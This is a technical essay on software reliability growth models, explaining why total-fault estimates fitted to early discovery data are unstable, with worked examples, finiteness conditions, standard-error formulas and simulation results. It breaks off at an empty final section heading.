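# Instability of total-fault estimates fitted to early discovery data

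## Fitting a discovery curve to estimate a total

A software reliability growth model is a formula for how the number of faults found in a program rises during testing. Testers fit the formula to the discoveries made so far to estimate, among other quantities, the total number of faults, including those not yet found. The first such models date from the early 1970s, and engineers still use them. For example, *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reviews eight in a study of how to forecast outages of machine-learning services. Estimates of the total have sometimes been good late in testing, but early on they can be many times too large, or infinite.

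The discovery curve is fitted to a list of the faults found so far. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, defines a failure as behaviour that departs from a program's specification, and a fault as the design defect that causes it. Testers run the program, trace each failure to its fault, and record how much testing they had done when they first found that fault. They count each fault only once, even if it causes more failures later. An AI evaluator's list of the capabilities a model has shown so far, with the effort it took to elicit each one, has the same form.

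Testers want the total because it tells them how many faults remain. If a program holds 100 faults and testers have found 80, users can run into at most 20 more. Wood (1996) explained to colleagues at the computer maker Tandem, in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, that the number remaining helps determine whether to ship, how much more testing to do if not, and how much support to budget for after release. The rate at which testers find faults is a poorer guide to what happens after release, because it is hard to convert hours of testing into hours of customer use.

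Wood's own predictions were close. For four Tandem releases, two of which Wood combined, the models predicted 33, 33 and 10 remaining faults, and 34, 28 and 9 were found in the first year in the field. But Wood cautioned that no single procedure had produced all three predictions, and that each release had needed some change to the data or the model.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

Wood tried nine models, and a simple one gave the most stable and most accurate predictions. It comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, who treated the running count of discoveries as a random process with a definite average curve. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, derives that curve from one proportionality: in any short stretch of testing, the expected number of discoveries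 is proportional to the expected number of faults still unfound. Write m(t) for the expected number found by effort t, a for the expected total, and b for the constant of proportionality. The discovery rate is then

m′(t) = b(a − m(t)),

and because the count starts at zero, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), with a discovery rate of ab·e^(−bt).

The curve rises fastest at the start and levels off at the value a. Actual counts vary around the curve according to a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, so where the curve is at 25, the count has a standard deviation of 5.

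*Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) defines the parameter a as the expected number of distinct faults that testing would find if it continued indefinitely. The detection rate b applies to each fault individually. If b is 0.01 per hour, each remaining fault has about a 1% chance of being found in the next hour.

### What the model assumes

The formula depends on the proportionality, and the proportionality depends on conditions that real test programmes meet only loosely.

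The first assumption is that every fault is equally easy to find. The same detection rate, b, applies to a crash on the opening screen and an error that appears only on the last day of a leap year. Wood thought the related assumption that failures are independent was reasonable at Tandem, except that a product that fell behind schedule and reached the testers only partly checked would yield far more than its share of faults. How much unequal detection rates distort the estimated total is a large, separate question that matters even when the discovery rate has clearly declined.

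Repair must also be immediate and perfect. In practice, a fault can sit in a queue for weeks while testers keep hitting it. Farr and Wood both suggest counting only the first encounter with each fault. That discards many reports, since Wood estimated that 30 to 40% of all problem reports at Tandem were duplicates or did not describe a fault. This remedy does not help when an unrepaired fault stops the tests from reaching other faults, because test hours then accumulate without any chance of a discovery.

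Fitting the curve also assumes that no new faults enter during testing. In practice, botched repairs introduce faults, and so do features that developers add during testing. Wood observed that faults introduced by a repair are less likely to be found, because testers usually recheck repaired code less thoroughly than they tested the original. Adding a lot of new code keeps the discovery rate up and makes the curve straighter.

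Finally, the effort must be steady, so that an hour of testing late in the programme is as effective as an hour at the start. The unit used to measure effort therefore matters. Some of Tandem's test suites ran a hundred tests in an hour, while more thorough tests took a day each, so the number of tests was a poor measure of effort. Wood tried calendar time, number of tests and processor time, and only processor time gave credible results. Even processor time is an uneven measure, because tests of unusual conditions find more faults per hour and reruns to confirm a repair find fewer.

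The model also assumes that testers use the program much as its eventual users will. Tandem's customers ran so many configurations that no test library could imitate them all. Testing of one kind finds only the faults it can reach, however long it continues, and *a* is an estimate of the number of those faults.

Wood did not think anyone could predict the combined effect of these violations. New features straighten the curve and reruns bend it more, so the errors may or may not partly cancel.

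### Exposure and the fraction found

How far testing has progressed depends on both the hours spent and how quickly faults tend to appear. A hundred hours is a lot of testing if the typical fault appears within ten hours, but very little if it takes a thousand. Exposure, defined here as x = bT, accounts for both, where b is the detection rate and T is the effort so far. The expected fraction of faults found is 1 − e^(−x).

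| Exposure x | Expected share found | Expected share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

At an exposure of 1, testing has lasted as long as an average fault takes to appear, and more than a third of the faults remain.

The right-hand column shows the share of faults left, which is also the current discovery rate as a share of the starting rate, because the rate begins at ab and has fallen to ab·e^(−x). If discoveries come half as fast as they did at first, half the faults remain. A tester who could measure that decline precisely would know how much was left. But the tester knows T and not b, so has to infer the exposure from the decline.

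### The Jelinski–Moranda model, and two kinds of total

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, had arrived at the same average curve seven years earlier. They worked at McDonnell Douglas Astronautics and, according to Farr, developed their model for a Navy software system and for parts of the Apollo program. It starts from a whole number N of faults. Each fault waits an exponentially distributed time before someone finds it, independently of the rest and at the same rate b. Once testers have found and removed i − 1 faults, N − i + 1 remain, and the average wait for the next discovery is

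1 / (b(N − i + 1)).

With ten faults and b at 0.01 per hour, on average the first discovery takes 10 hours, the sixth comes 20 hours after the fifth, and the last comes 100 hours after the ninth. Each repair lowers the overall discovery rate by the same amount, b. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found those equal steps implausible because even a programmer who is certain that a repair worked cannot know whether it removed a large or a small fault.

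Pai calls the two models mathematically equivalent, which is true of their average curves, but the total means something different in each. In Jelinski–Moranda, N is the actual number of faults in the particular program. In Goel–Okumoto, the number of faults in any one program is random, and a is its mean. An expected total of 100 is therefore compatible with a program that contains 92 faults or 109, and a may be a fractional number such as 37.4.

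The estimate of how many faults remain depends on whether the total is the actual number or only the expected number. Suppose the tester knows that the total is 100 and the exposure is 1. The curve predicts 63 discoveries, and the tester has made 70. If 100 is the actual total, 30 faults remain. If 100 is only the expected total, the expected number remaining is still 37, because a program that has yielded more faults than predicted probably had more to begin with.

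### Maximum likelihood

Nobody knows a or b beforehand, and the usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood. The estimates are the pair of values under which the recorded discoveries would have been most probable.

For the Goel–Okumoto model half of this is easy. Whatever the value of b, the best a is the one whose curve passes through the number n found by effort T:

a = n / (1 − e^(−bT)).

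The estimated total is the number found divided by the fraction found. Forty discoveries at an exposure of 1 give an estimate of about 63. The parameter b is hard to estimate because, apart from its product with a, it affects the record only through the bend in the curve.

Wood notes that maximum likelihood has excellent statistical properties in large samples but that test records are usually small. Finding the best-fitting curve also does not provide evidence of its shape beyond the data. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives an example with a different growth formula, fitted to 14 days of IBM failure data. The fitted curve bends steadily upwards over those 14 days. When the same curve is extended to 21 days, it has a turning point at about day 14.6. No data were added, so the turning point is a product of the formula. An estimated total is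 also a product of the formula when all the discoveries lie on the first stretch of the curve, long before it levels off.

### Why the early curve is nearly straight

While bt is small, e^(−bt) is very close to 1 − bt + (bt)²/2, and the expected number of discoveries becomes

m(t) ≈ abt(1 − bt/2).

The factor abt is a straight line with slope ab. The factor in brackets bends the curve below that line, but only by 5% at an exposure of 0.1. Early discoveries therefore give a fair estimate of the product ab, but little information about whether there are many faults that are hard to find or a few that are easy to find.

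Suppose testers have found 10 faults in 100 hours. Each row below describes a Goel–Okumoto curve that passes through 10 faults at hour 100.

| Expected total a | Detection rate b, per hour | Starting rate ab, per hour | Expected found by hour 50 | Expected left at hour 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0051 | 0.128 | 5.6 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.0022 | 0.112 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.105 | 5.1 | 90 |
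| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.101 | 5.0 | 990 |

The totals differ by a factor of forty, but the expected counts at the halfway mark differ by only about half a fault. Given ten discoveries, chance alone moves the actual halfway count by about 1.6 in either direction. A record with five discoveries in each 50-hour half is close to the expected counts in every row.

Littlewood and Sofer describe the same difficulty geometrically. Plotted against the number of faults already found, the Jelinski–Moranda discovery rate is a straight line that falls from a height of N times b to zero at N. Early data lie at the left end of the line. They determine its starting height reasonably well, and that height stays finite even when the best-fitting N is infinite. But N is far to the right of the data, so a slight error in the slope changes its estimate greatly.

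Wood's estimate was unstable in week 7 of testing on Tandem's third release. The fit gave a total of 5,000 faults when effort was measured in test hours, but 400 when the same effort was expressed as a percentage of the planned hours. The correct total was about 100. Changing the units should not affect the total, so the most likely explanation is that a wide range of totals fitted almost equally well and the software stopped its search at different points in that range.

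A release decision requires more than the product ab. Farr describes a rule by Okumoto and Goel that weighs the cost of fixing a fault during testing (C₁), the higher cost of fixing it in use (C₂) and the cost of an hour of testing (C₃). Under this rule, testing should stop when the discovery rate ab·e^(−bT) falls to C₃/(C₂ − C₁), because another hour would then cost as much as it is expected to save. If C₂ − C₁ equals the cost of 20 hours of testing, testing should stop when discoveries fall to one every 20 hours. That happens after about 184 hours of testing if the first row of the table is right, but after about 6,950 hours if the last row is right.

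## When the fit returns an infinite total or says nothing is left

Ten discoveries in 100 hours can fit a total of 1,000 faults almost as well as a total of 25. For some records, the fit keeps improving as the total grows, so the best-fitting total is infinite. For others, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate equals the number already found, which would mean that no faults remain. A tester can use the average of the discovery times to work out which result to expect, without running fitting software.

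### The condition for a finite total

Suppose the n discoveries came at efforts t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The logarithm of the Goel–Okumoto likelihood is

n log(ab) − b(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) − a(1 − e^(−bT)).

The times enter only through their sum, so the fit uses nothing about them except their mean. Substituting a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)) leaves a function of b alone, and setting its slope to zero gives

1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1) = mean discovery time.

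The left side is the average discovery time, given a detection rate of b, of the faults found by effort T. If b is large, discoveries bunch near the start and this average is small. As b falls towards zero, discoveries spread more evenly over the test and the average rises towards T/2 without reaching it. The equation therefore has exactly one solution if the observed mean discovery time is below T/2, and none otherwise.

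If the mean discovery time is T/2 or later, the likelihood keeps rising as b shrinks towards zero. The corresponding a grows without limit, but the product ab approaches n/T. The fitted curve becomes a straight line, so the program appears to have an unlimited number of faults.

The table gives the estimate for ten discoveries in 100 hours.

| Mean discovery time | Fitted exposure | Estimated total |
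|---|---|---|
| Hour 50 or later | 0 | infinite |
| Hour 49 | 0.12 | 88 |
| Hour 45 | 0.60 | 22 |
| Hour 40 | 1.23 | 14.1 |
| Hour 30 | 2.67 | 10.7 |
| Hour 20 | 4.80 | 10.1 |

Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, in *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, credit the condition to Moek (1984). Hossain and Dahiya (1993) also published a necessary and sufficient condition for the Goel–Okumoto estimates to be finite, positive and unique.

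### The same calculation as a trend test

Statisticians have long used the mean discovery time to check whether events are becoming rarer. If the rate is constant, the times are scattered evenly between 0 and T, so their mean should be near T/2. The Laplace trend test measures the distance from T/2 in standard deviations:

U = (mean discovery time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

A negative U means that discoveries came early on the whole, as expected if faults are running out. The Goel–Okumoto total is finite exactly when U is negative.

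But a finite estimate is weak evidence that the discovery rate has fallen, because the trend test requires U to be well below zero. At the usual one-sided 5% level, U must be below −1.645. For ten discoveries in 100 hours, that means a mean discovery time before hour 35, and a mean at hour 35 gives an estimated total of 11.7. Any estimate above about 12 from ten discoveries therefore rests on a decline too slight for the test to distinguish from a constant rate.

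A more sophisticated test would not help much. Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, studied the Jelinski–Moranda model when the number of faults is large and testing stops after a preset number of discoveries. In that setting, when the decline in the discovery rate is only just detectable, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on the corresponding trend statistic.

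### How often it happens when the model is true

An infinite estimate can occur even when the model's assumptions hold. If the rate is constant, the mean discovery time is equally likely to fall on either side of T/2, so the chance of an infinite estimate is exactly one half for any number of discoveries. If the rate falls as the model assumes, the chance is lower but can still be considerable.

Given the number of discoveries, their times behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution cut off at T. At an exposure of 1, each draw has a mean of 0.418T and a standard deviation of 0.282T. The mean of five draws has a standard deviation of 0.126T, so T/2 is 0.65 standard deviations above the expected value. Under a normal approximation, the mean has a 26% chance of reaching T/2. The table's values were calculated the same way, with a small correction for skewness.

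| Expected share found | 5 discoveries | 7 discoveries | 20 discoveries | 50 discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 37% | 35% | 26% | 15% |
| 63% | 26% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 86% | 10% | 6% | 0.5% | below 0.01% |

With five discoveries, the estimate is infinite about a quarter of the time even though testers have probably found most of the faults. It can still be infinite with twenty discoveries, unless testing is well advanced.

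These figures assume that testing stops at a time fixed beforehand. A tester who refits the curve immediately after each discovery will get infinite totals more often, because the latest discovery always falls at the end of the record and raises the mean discovery time. With ten discoveries and a constant rate, the chance of an infinite total rises from 50% to about 72%.

Large counts do not remove the problem if the program is large too. For the Jelinski–Moranda model, Berchenko derives an approximate chance of an infinite estimate after m discoveries out of N:

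Φ(−m^(3/2) / (√12 · N)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. A program with 10,000 faults, of which testers have found 1,000, still has about an 18% chance of an infinite estimate. By the time testers have found m faults, the discovery rate has fallen by a fraction m/N. Chance variation blurs the measured rate by a fraction of about 1/√m, so the decline stands out only when m/N is large compared with 1/√m. That happens once m is of the order of N^(2/3). By the same formula, testers would need about 1,480 of the 10,000 faults to bring the chance down to 5%.

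That calculation relies on steady testing effort. If testing effectiveness may drift at an unknown rate, discoveries could fall because of the drift rather than because fewer faults remain. The fit then has to rely on the curvature of the decline, which is a far weaker signal. Berchenko finds that the number of discoveries needed rises from the order of N^(2/3) to N^(4/5). In the example with 1,000 of 10,000 faults found, the expected signal drops from 0.91 standard deviations to about 0.01. Berchenko advises recording changes in effort where possible, so that the fit does not have to estimate them.

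### The Jelinski–Moranda condition

Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for finite estimates in the Jelinski–Moranda model. Littlewood and Sofer restate it in terms of the waits between discoveries. The estimate is finite if the least-squares line of wait against position in the sequence slopes upwards, meaning the waits are lengthening, and infinite if the line is flat or slopes downwards.

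For a test that stops at a fixed effort T, Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, prove the condition by elementary calculus. They note that Joe and Reid (1985) had obtained similar results with heavier mathematics. The estimate is infinite when the sum of the discovery times is at least T(n + 1)/2, which means a mean of at least

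(T/2)(1 + 1/n).

This threshold is slightly later than the T/2 of the Goel–Okumoto model. With five discoveries it is 0.6T, and with fifty it is 0.51T.

The difference comes from what each model assumes about the total. When the total is a fixed number N, the count of faults found varies less than a Poisson count, and it varies least when most of the N have been found. A small N that predicts the observed count therefore fits slightly better than a large N that predicts the same count. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the total varies from program to program, and a small total no longer has this advantage.

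With few discoveries, the gap between the Goel–Okumoto and Jelinski–Moranda thresholds can determine whether an estimate is finite. Geurts and colleagues list the failures of an information system that registered aircraft movements. The tenth came after 40,470 seconds of processor time, and the mean of the ten failure times was 21,978 seconds. If testing is taken to end at the tenth failure, the Goel–Okumoto threshold is 20,235 seconds and the Jelinski–Moranda threshold is 22,259. The mean lies between them, so the Goel–Okumoto estimate is infinite, while Geurts and colleagues report a Jelinski–Moranda estimate of 123.6 faults.

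### An estimate equal to the number found

The advantage of a small total can also carry the Jelinski–Moranda estimate to the lowest value it can take, which is n. Comparing the likelihood at N = n with the likelihood at N = n + 1, using the ratio that Finkelstein and colleagues derive, shows that the estimate is n whenever the sum of the discovery times is below

T / ((n + 1)^(1/n) − 1).

The table expresses both thresholds as mean discovery times.

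| Discoveries | Estimate equals n if the mean is below | Estimate is infinite if the mean is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68T | 0.75T |
| 5 | 0.46T | 0.60T |
| 10 | 0.37T | 0.55T |
| 20 | 0.30T | 0.525T |
| 50 | 0.24T | 0.51T |

With a single discovery, the estimate is always one. With five, the estimate is finite and greater than five only if the mean discovery time falls within a narrow band. If the exposure is 1, testers can expect to have found 63% of the faults. When they have found five at that exposure, the estimate is exactly five, meaning no faults are left, about 65% of the time. It is infinite about 8% of the time and falls between the two in only about one record in four.

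A short quiet spell can move the estimate from one boundary to the other. Suppose testers find faults at hours 20, 40, 65, 80 and 95. At hour 100 the mean discovery time is 60 hours, or 0.6T, so the Jelinski–Moranda estimate is infinite. They test for another 30 hours and find nothing. The mean is still 60 hours, but that is now 0.46T, and the estimate is exactly five, the number already found. Such a quiet spell is unremarkable, since 30 hours without a discovery has a 22% chance at a constant rate of one discovery every 20 hours. The data also don't strongly favour the new estimate, as they are only 1.8 times as probable under a total of five as under an infinite total.

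The Goel–Okumoto estimate for the same record goes from infinite at hour 100 to about 13 at hour 130. It always exceeds n, because it is n divided by the fraction found, which is less than one. It would equal n only if detection were infinitely fast, which would put every discovery at the very start.

The estimated total can be so close to n, the number of faults found, that the difference doesn't matter in practice. If the mean discovery time is a fifth of the total effort, the fitted exposure is 4.8 and the estimate exceeds n by 0.8%. For 25 discoveries, the expected total is 25.2, with 0.2 faults remaining. If the mean is a tenth of the effort, the estimate is 25.001. A report that rounds to whole faults would show none left, just as the Jelinski–Moranda fit does.

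### Musa's failure records

John Musa of Bell Labs published failure records from seventeen systems, measured in execution time, and Littlewood and Sofer used several of them to examine the Jelinski–Moranda estimates. Fits to these data sometimes give an infinite total and sometimes a total equal to the number of faults already found, and sometimes both results occur in the same record.

For System 5, the estimate stayed infinite through the first 150 failures. Littlewood and Sofer add that this seldom happens in real data except early in debugging, when there are few failures to fit. The model could still produce such a long run if the program had thousands of faults. Berchenko's formula gives a 46% chance of an infinite estimate after 150 of 5,300 faults have been discovered. Another possibility is that reliability was not improving. Simple trend tests found reliability growth in only a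 few of Musa's programs, and Littlewood and Sofer recommend a model that allows reliability to worsen as well as improve.

System 3 had 38 recorded failures. After the 7th and 8th, the estimated total equalled the number of faults already found, which implied that none remained. The estimate was infinite after the 12th failure, and it again implied that no faults remained after every failure from the 25th to the 38th. All but the last of the estimates in that final run of fourteen were followed by another recorded failure, and the 28th failure came six seconds after the 27th.

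The pattern for System 40 was more extreme. Many estimates in the first half of the record were infinite. From the 76th failure to the 99th, every estimate wrongly equalled the number of faults already found. Trend tests showed significant improvement over the whole record but not within either half, which suggests a sudden change partway through. Musa could not recall any change in the testing that would explain it. Littlewood and Sofer also suspected that some of the very short waits came from imperfect repairs, so this record is poorer evidence about the estimator than System 3's.

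These late failures are a reason to doubt an estimate that no faults remain. Forman and Singpurwalla had found that the estimates are trustworthy only near the end of debugging, when the true total is barely larger than the number found. Littlewood and Sofer reply that a tester cannot know when debugging has reached that point, and that an estimate close to the number found often appears well before it. They attribute the repeated underestimates partly to faults having unequal detection rates.

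Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian version of the model gives a probability that the program is fault-free, instead of a single best estimate of the total. For System 3, while the maximum likelihood estimate was zero remaining faults, that probability ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. These values are still high for a program that kept failing, and Littlewood and Sofer acknowledge that their version remained too optimistic. But a probability of 0.34 after the 27th failure would have given a tester less reason to stop than an estimate of zero remaining faults.

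### Is an infinite total only a solver failure?

Fitting software usually searches for the best parameters by repeatedly improving a guess. When the best total is infinite, the search cannot reach it, so the program may stop with a warning that it did not converge, or print whatever large number it had reached. Littlewood and Sofer note that users easily mistake this for a numerical fault. Users who do so will naturally try other starting values or a better algorithm until a finite answer appears.

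In these cases, the likelihood has no maximum at a finite total. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to b is n times the amount by which the left side of the fitting equation exceeds the mean discovery time. When that mean is T/2 or later, the slope is negative for every positive b. The search has therefore not missed a peak, and any finite total the software prints fits worse than a larger one would. The Jelinski–Moranda likelihood behaves the same way past its own threshold.

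Changing the estimation method will change the estimated total. *Estimating the number of faults in a software program*, a 1987 Bell Labs memorandum, tried maximum likelihood, a jackknife estimator (which combines estimates made with parts of the data left out) and a simple Bayesian estimator on an exponential model. It leaves open whether failure or bias is inherent in the model or the right method had not yet been found. It favours the first explanation but offers no proof. The near-straight early curve supports that judgement, because when the record shows no decline, a method that always returns a finite total gets its upper limit mostly from its assumptions.

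Littlewood and Verrall recommend checking the finiteness condition before using the model. They attribute many of its nonsensical results to data in which reliability was getting worse. That explanation applies better to a long record, such as System 5's, than to a short one, where chance alone often produces an infinite estimate.

An infinite estimate is also compatible with a small total. If five discoveries have a mean time of exactly T/2, the best-fitting Goel–Okumoto total is infinite, but the record is 81% as probable under an expected total of 7.9 as under an infinite one. A tester can fully report the result of the fit by stating that the record shows no decline in the discovery rate and giving the rate, n/T.

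## Why finite estimates swing as data arrive

Even when discoveries come early enough to give a finite total, two more days of testing can double that total or make it infinite. Suppose testers work for ten days and find five faults, on days 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. The times add up to 22, so the mean discovery time is day 4.4. That is before the halfway point, day 5, so the Goel–Okumoto total is finite. To calculate it, divide both sides of the fitting equation by T, which leaves the exposure x as the only unknown:

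1/x − 1/(e^x − 1) = mean discovery time ÷ T.

The right side is 4.4 ÷ 10, or 0.44. The left side is 0.459 when x is 0.5 and 0.418 when x is 1, so x lies between 0.5 and 1, and trial and error gives 0.726. At that exposure the expected fraction found is 1 − e^(−0.726), or 0.516. Dividing the five faults found by 0.516 gives an estimated total of 9.7.

The testers carry on for two more days and refit the curve on day 12. The table shows the same calculation for three possible outcomes.

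| Record | Faults found | Mean discovery time ÷ T | Fitted exposure | Fraction found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 5 | 0.440 | 0.73 | 52% | 9.7 |
| Day 12, nothing more found | 5 | 0.367 | 1.67 | 81% | 6.2 |
| Day 12, one fault on day 11 | 6 | 0.458 | 0.50 | 39% | 15.2 |
| Day 12, faults on days 11 and 12 | 7 | 0.536 | 0 | 0% | infinite |

On day 10 the testers would have reported about five faults remaining. Two days later they would report one, nine or no finite number, depending on the new data.

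None of these outcomes is very unlikely. If the day-10 fit were exactly right, the testers could expect 0.63 discoveries in the next two days. They would have a 53% chance of finding nothing, a 34% chance of finding one fault and a 13% chance of finding two or more. Two or more discoveries always make the estimated total infinite, because they bring the mean discovery time to day 6 or later. So even a perfect estimate of 9.7 would have a 13% chance of being replaced by an infinite one by day 12.

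The exact time of a single discovery can also change the estimate. If the sixth fault is found just after day 10, the estimated total on day 12 is about 12 faults, but if it is found at the very end of day 12, the estimate is about 21.

The Jelinski–Moranda estimates for the same records are lower but no steadier. On day 10 the fit gives a total of 5 faults, which means none are left. On day 12 it gives 5 if no more faults have been found, 7 if one more has, and 19 if two more have.

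### Dividing by an uncertain slope

The total is the starting discovery rate, ab, divided by the slope, b, of the falling line that Littlewood and Sofer describe. The table gives the starting rate and slope for each of the four records.

| Record | Starting rate, faults per day | Fall in the rate per fault found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0.70 | 0.073 | 9.7 |
| Day 12, nothing more found | 0.86 | 0.139 | 6.2 |
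| Day 12, one fault on day 11 | 0.64 | 0.042 | 15.2 |
| Day 12, faults on days 11 and 12 | 0.58 | 0 | infinite |

The highest starting rate is only about one and a half times the lowest, but the slope ranges from 0.139 down to zero, so changes in the estimated total come mainly from the slope.

An error in the slope changes the estimated total more when the slope is too low than when it is too high. With the starting rate held at 0.70, raising the slope from 0.073 to 0.113 reduces the total from 9.7 to about 6, while lowering it by the same amount, to 0.033, increases the total to about 21. Overestimates of the total can therefore be much further from the truth than underestimates.

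Littlewood and Sofer explain that only late estimates can be trusted because, near the end of debugging, the data cover almost the whole line and little extrapolation remains. They note that this does not account for the repeated underestimates in real failure records.

### The size of the error

The shape of the likelihood around its peak gives an approximate size for these errors. The flatter the likelihood is near the best estimate, the larger the error, because the data do less to rule out nearby values. The second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the peak measure how steeply it falls on either side.

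For the Goel–Okumoto log-likelihood, replace n by its expected value, a(1 − e^(−x)), and reverse the signs of the second derivatives. That gives three quantities:

- for a alone, A = (1 − e^(−x)) / a
- for b alone, B = (a/b²)(1 − e^(−x) − x²e^(−x))
- for a and b together, C = (x/b)e^(−x)

The approximate variance of the estimated total is B / (AB − C²). Dividing by a² turns this into a relative variance, which simplifies to

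(e^x − 1 − x²) / [a(e^x + e^(−x) − 2 − x²)].

Its square root is the standard error as a fraction of the total. A standard error of 25% on a total of 100 means about two-thirds of estimates would fall between 75 and 125, if the errors are normally distributed.

The term C accounts for the variance added by not knowing the detection rate, b. If the testers knew b, the relative variance would be 1/n, and 84 discoveries would give a standard error of 11%. If they have to estimate b from the same 84 discoveries, and those make up 63% of the faults, the standard error is 25%.

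van Pul (1992), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability*, gives the corresponding variance for the Jelinski–Moranda model:

N(1 − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x) − 2 − x²).

For equal totals, the Goel–Okumoto variance is larger by exactly a, which is the variance of the actual number of faults.

More testing cannot remove that variation. As exposure grows, the relative variance of the Goel–Okumoto total falls towards a limit of 1/a, because even a complete list of one program's faults is only one draw from the distribution. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves the related result that the estimates do not converge on the true parameters as the observation period grows without limit.

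### How many discoveries a useful estimate needs

Early in testing, when x is small, the relative variance is close to 12/(a·x³). The number found is then about a times x, so the same expression can be written as

12/(n·x²).

Because of the factor x², even a large count gives a poor estimate when it is a small share of the faults. The early form overstates the variance by about 10% at an exposure of 0.1 and about 60% at 0.5, so the table uses the full formula to show what testers need for a standard error of 25%.

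| Expected share found | Exposure | Discoveries needed | Faults the program must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.2 | about 3,900 | about 21,700 |
| 39% | 0.5 | about 480 | about 1,200 |
| 63% | 1 | 84 | 133 |
| 86% | 2 | 22 | 25 |
| 95% | 3 | 17 | 18 |

The last column shows a limit on what a tester can achieve by waiting for more discoveries, since a program with 30 faults cannot yield 84. When the tester has found 63% of that program's faults, or about 19, the standard error is 53%. The estimate can be improved only by testing until most of the faults have been found, and by then it is less needed.

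While the discovery curve is still nearly straight, doubling the test effort divides the standard error by about 2.8, partly because there are more discoveries and partly because the bend is easier to see. But the standard error starts out very large. A program with 10,000 faults needs about 2,260 discoveries before the standard error falls to 25%, which is more than the 1,480 needed to cut the chance of an infinite estimate to 5%.

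The starting rate is much easier to estimate than the total number of faults. After 100 discoveries, when 39% of the faults have been found, the standard error is about 19% for the starting rate and about 55% for the total.

The formula fails for very small counts. For the five discoveries in ten days, it gives a standard error of 15 faults on an estimated total of 9.7, so one standard error below the estimate is negative. With so few discoveries, the estimates are too skewed, and too often infinite, for a standard error to describe them.

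### Simulated test records

Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared the theoretical standard errors with simulations. They simulated a program with 400 faults, all equally easy to find, and generated 500 test records at each of several exposures. The table shows their results for the Jelinski–Moranda setting, in which testers remove each fault when they find it. The last column is calculated from the exact condition for a finite Jelinski–Moranda total.

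| Exposure | Theoretical standard error | Observed, successful fits only | Reported failures | Infinite estimates expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 737 | 111 | 54% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 248 | 98.8 | 48% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 128 | 82.9 | 37% | about 1% |
| 0.8 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 17% | below 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 8% | below 0.1% |

The theoretical and simulated standard errors match at an exposure of 1. At 0.2, when testers have found about 18% of the faults, the theoretical standard error is nearly twice the total number of faults. The standard error observed in the simulation is much smaller, but it excludes more than half of the records.

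Lloyd and colleagues describe the failures as simulations that gave no finite estimate, and they attribute such failures to records in which the discovery rate appears to rise. The reported failure rates are too high for this to be the whole explanation. Even with a constant discovery rate, fewer than half of the Jelinski–Moranda estimates would be infinite, so infinite estimates could account for all of the reported 54% only by chance. At an exposure of 0.6, the reported rate is 37% and the expected rate is 1%, a difference far too large to be chance.

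A second set of their simulations has the same problem. In that design, testers also record each repeat encounter with a fault, and the estimate is infinite only if no fault comes up twice. With 400 faults and an exposure of 0.2, that happens in about one in a thousand records, yet the reported failure rate is 35%. The failures may therefore include searches that stopped before reaching a large but finite total. Discarding large totals would also help explain why the observed standard errors are so low at small exposures. The theoretical column is the safer guide to how unstable the estimates are, and the failure rates are not a reliable measure of the chance of an infinite total.

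The design with repeat finds also supports the view that the unknown detection rate causes most of the instability. Testers know how many faults they have already found, so the frequency of repeat finds gives them a separate estimate of b. This lowers the theoretical standard error from 737 to 137 at an exposure of 0.2, and from 54 to 24 at an exposure of 1.

van Pul ran larger simulations of the Jelinski–Moranda model, with 10,000 records for each program size and an exposure of 1. For 5,000 faults, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 192, almost exactly as the formula predicts. For 500 faults it was 71, when the formula gives 61. For 50 faults it was 15, when the formula gives 19. The low figure for 50 faults is not good news about small programs. About 3% of such records have an infinite estimate, which no standard deviation can include. The distribution was also strongly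 lopsided, with a long tail of high estimates, and the skewness was still noticeable at 5,000 faults.

Estimates can remain scattered late in testing. *Development and Evaluation of Software Reliability Estimators*, a University of Utah study from the 1970s, simulated 1,000 programs with 60 faults each and fitted the model after 50 had been found. The median estimate was about 60, but a few runs gave more than 150. In another 20 runs, after testers had found 100 of 120 faults and corrected them in batches, the maximum likelihood estimates of the total ranged from 112 to 140.

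The Utah study also fitted each of the 20 records by several methods. A record that gave a high total under one method usually gave a high total under the others. In one run, where the true total was 120, maximum likelihood gave 140, and two versions of least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the data, gave 138 and 142. Most of the error therefore came from the chance timing of the discoveries, and agreement between methods did not show that the total was right.

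### Week by week at Tandem

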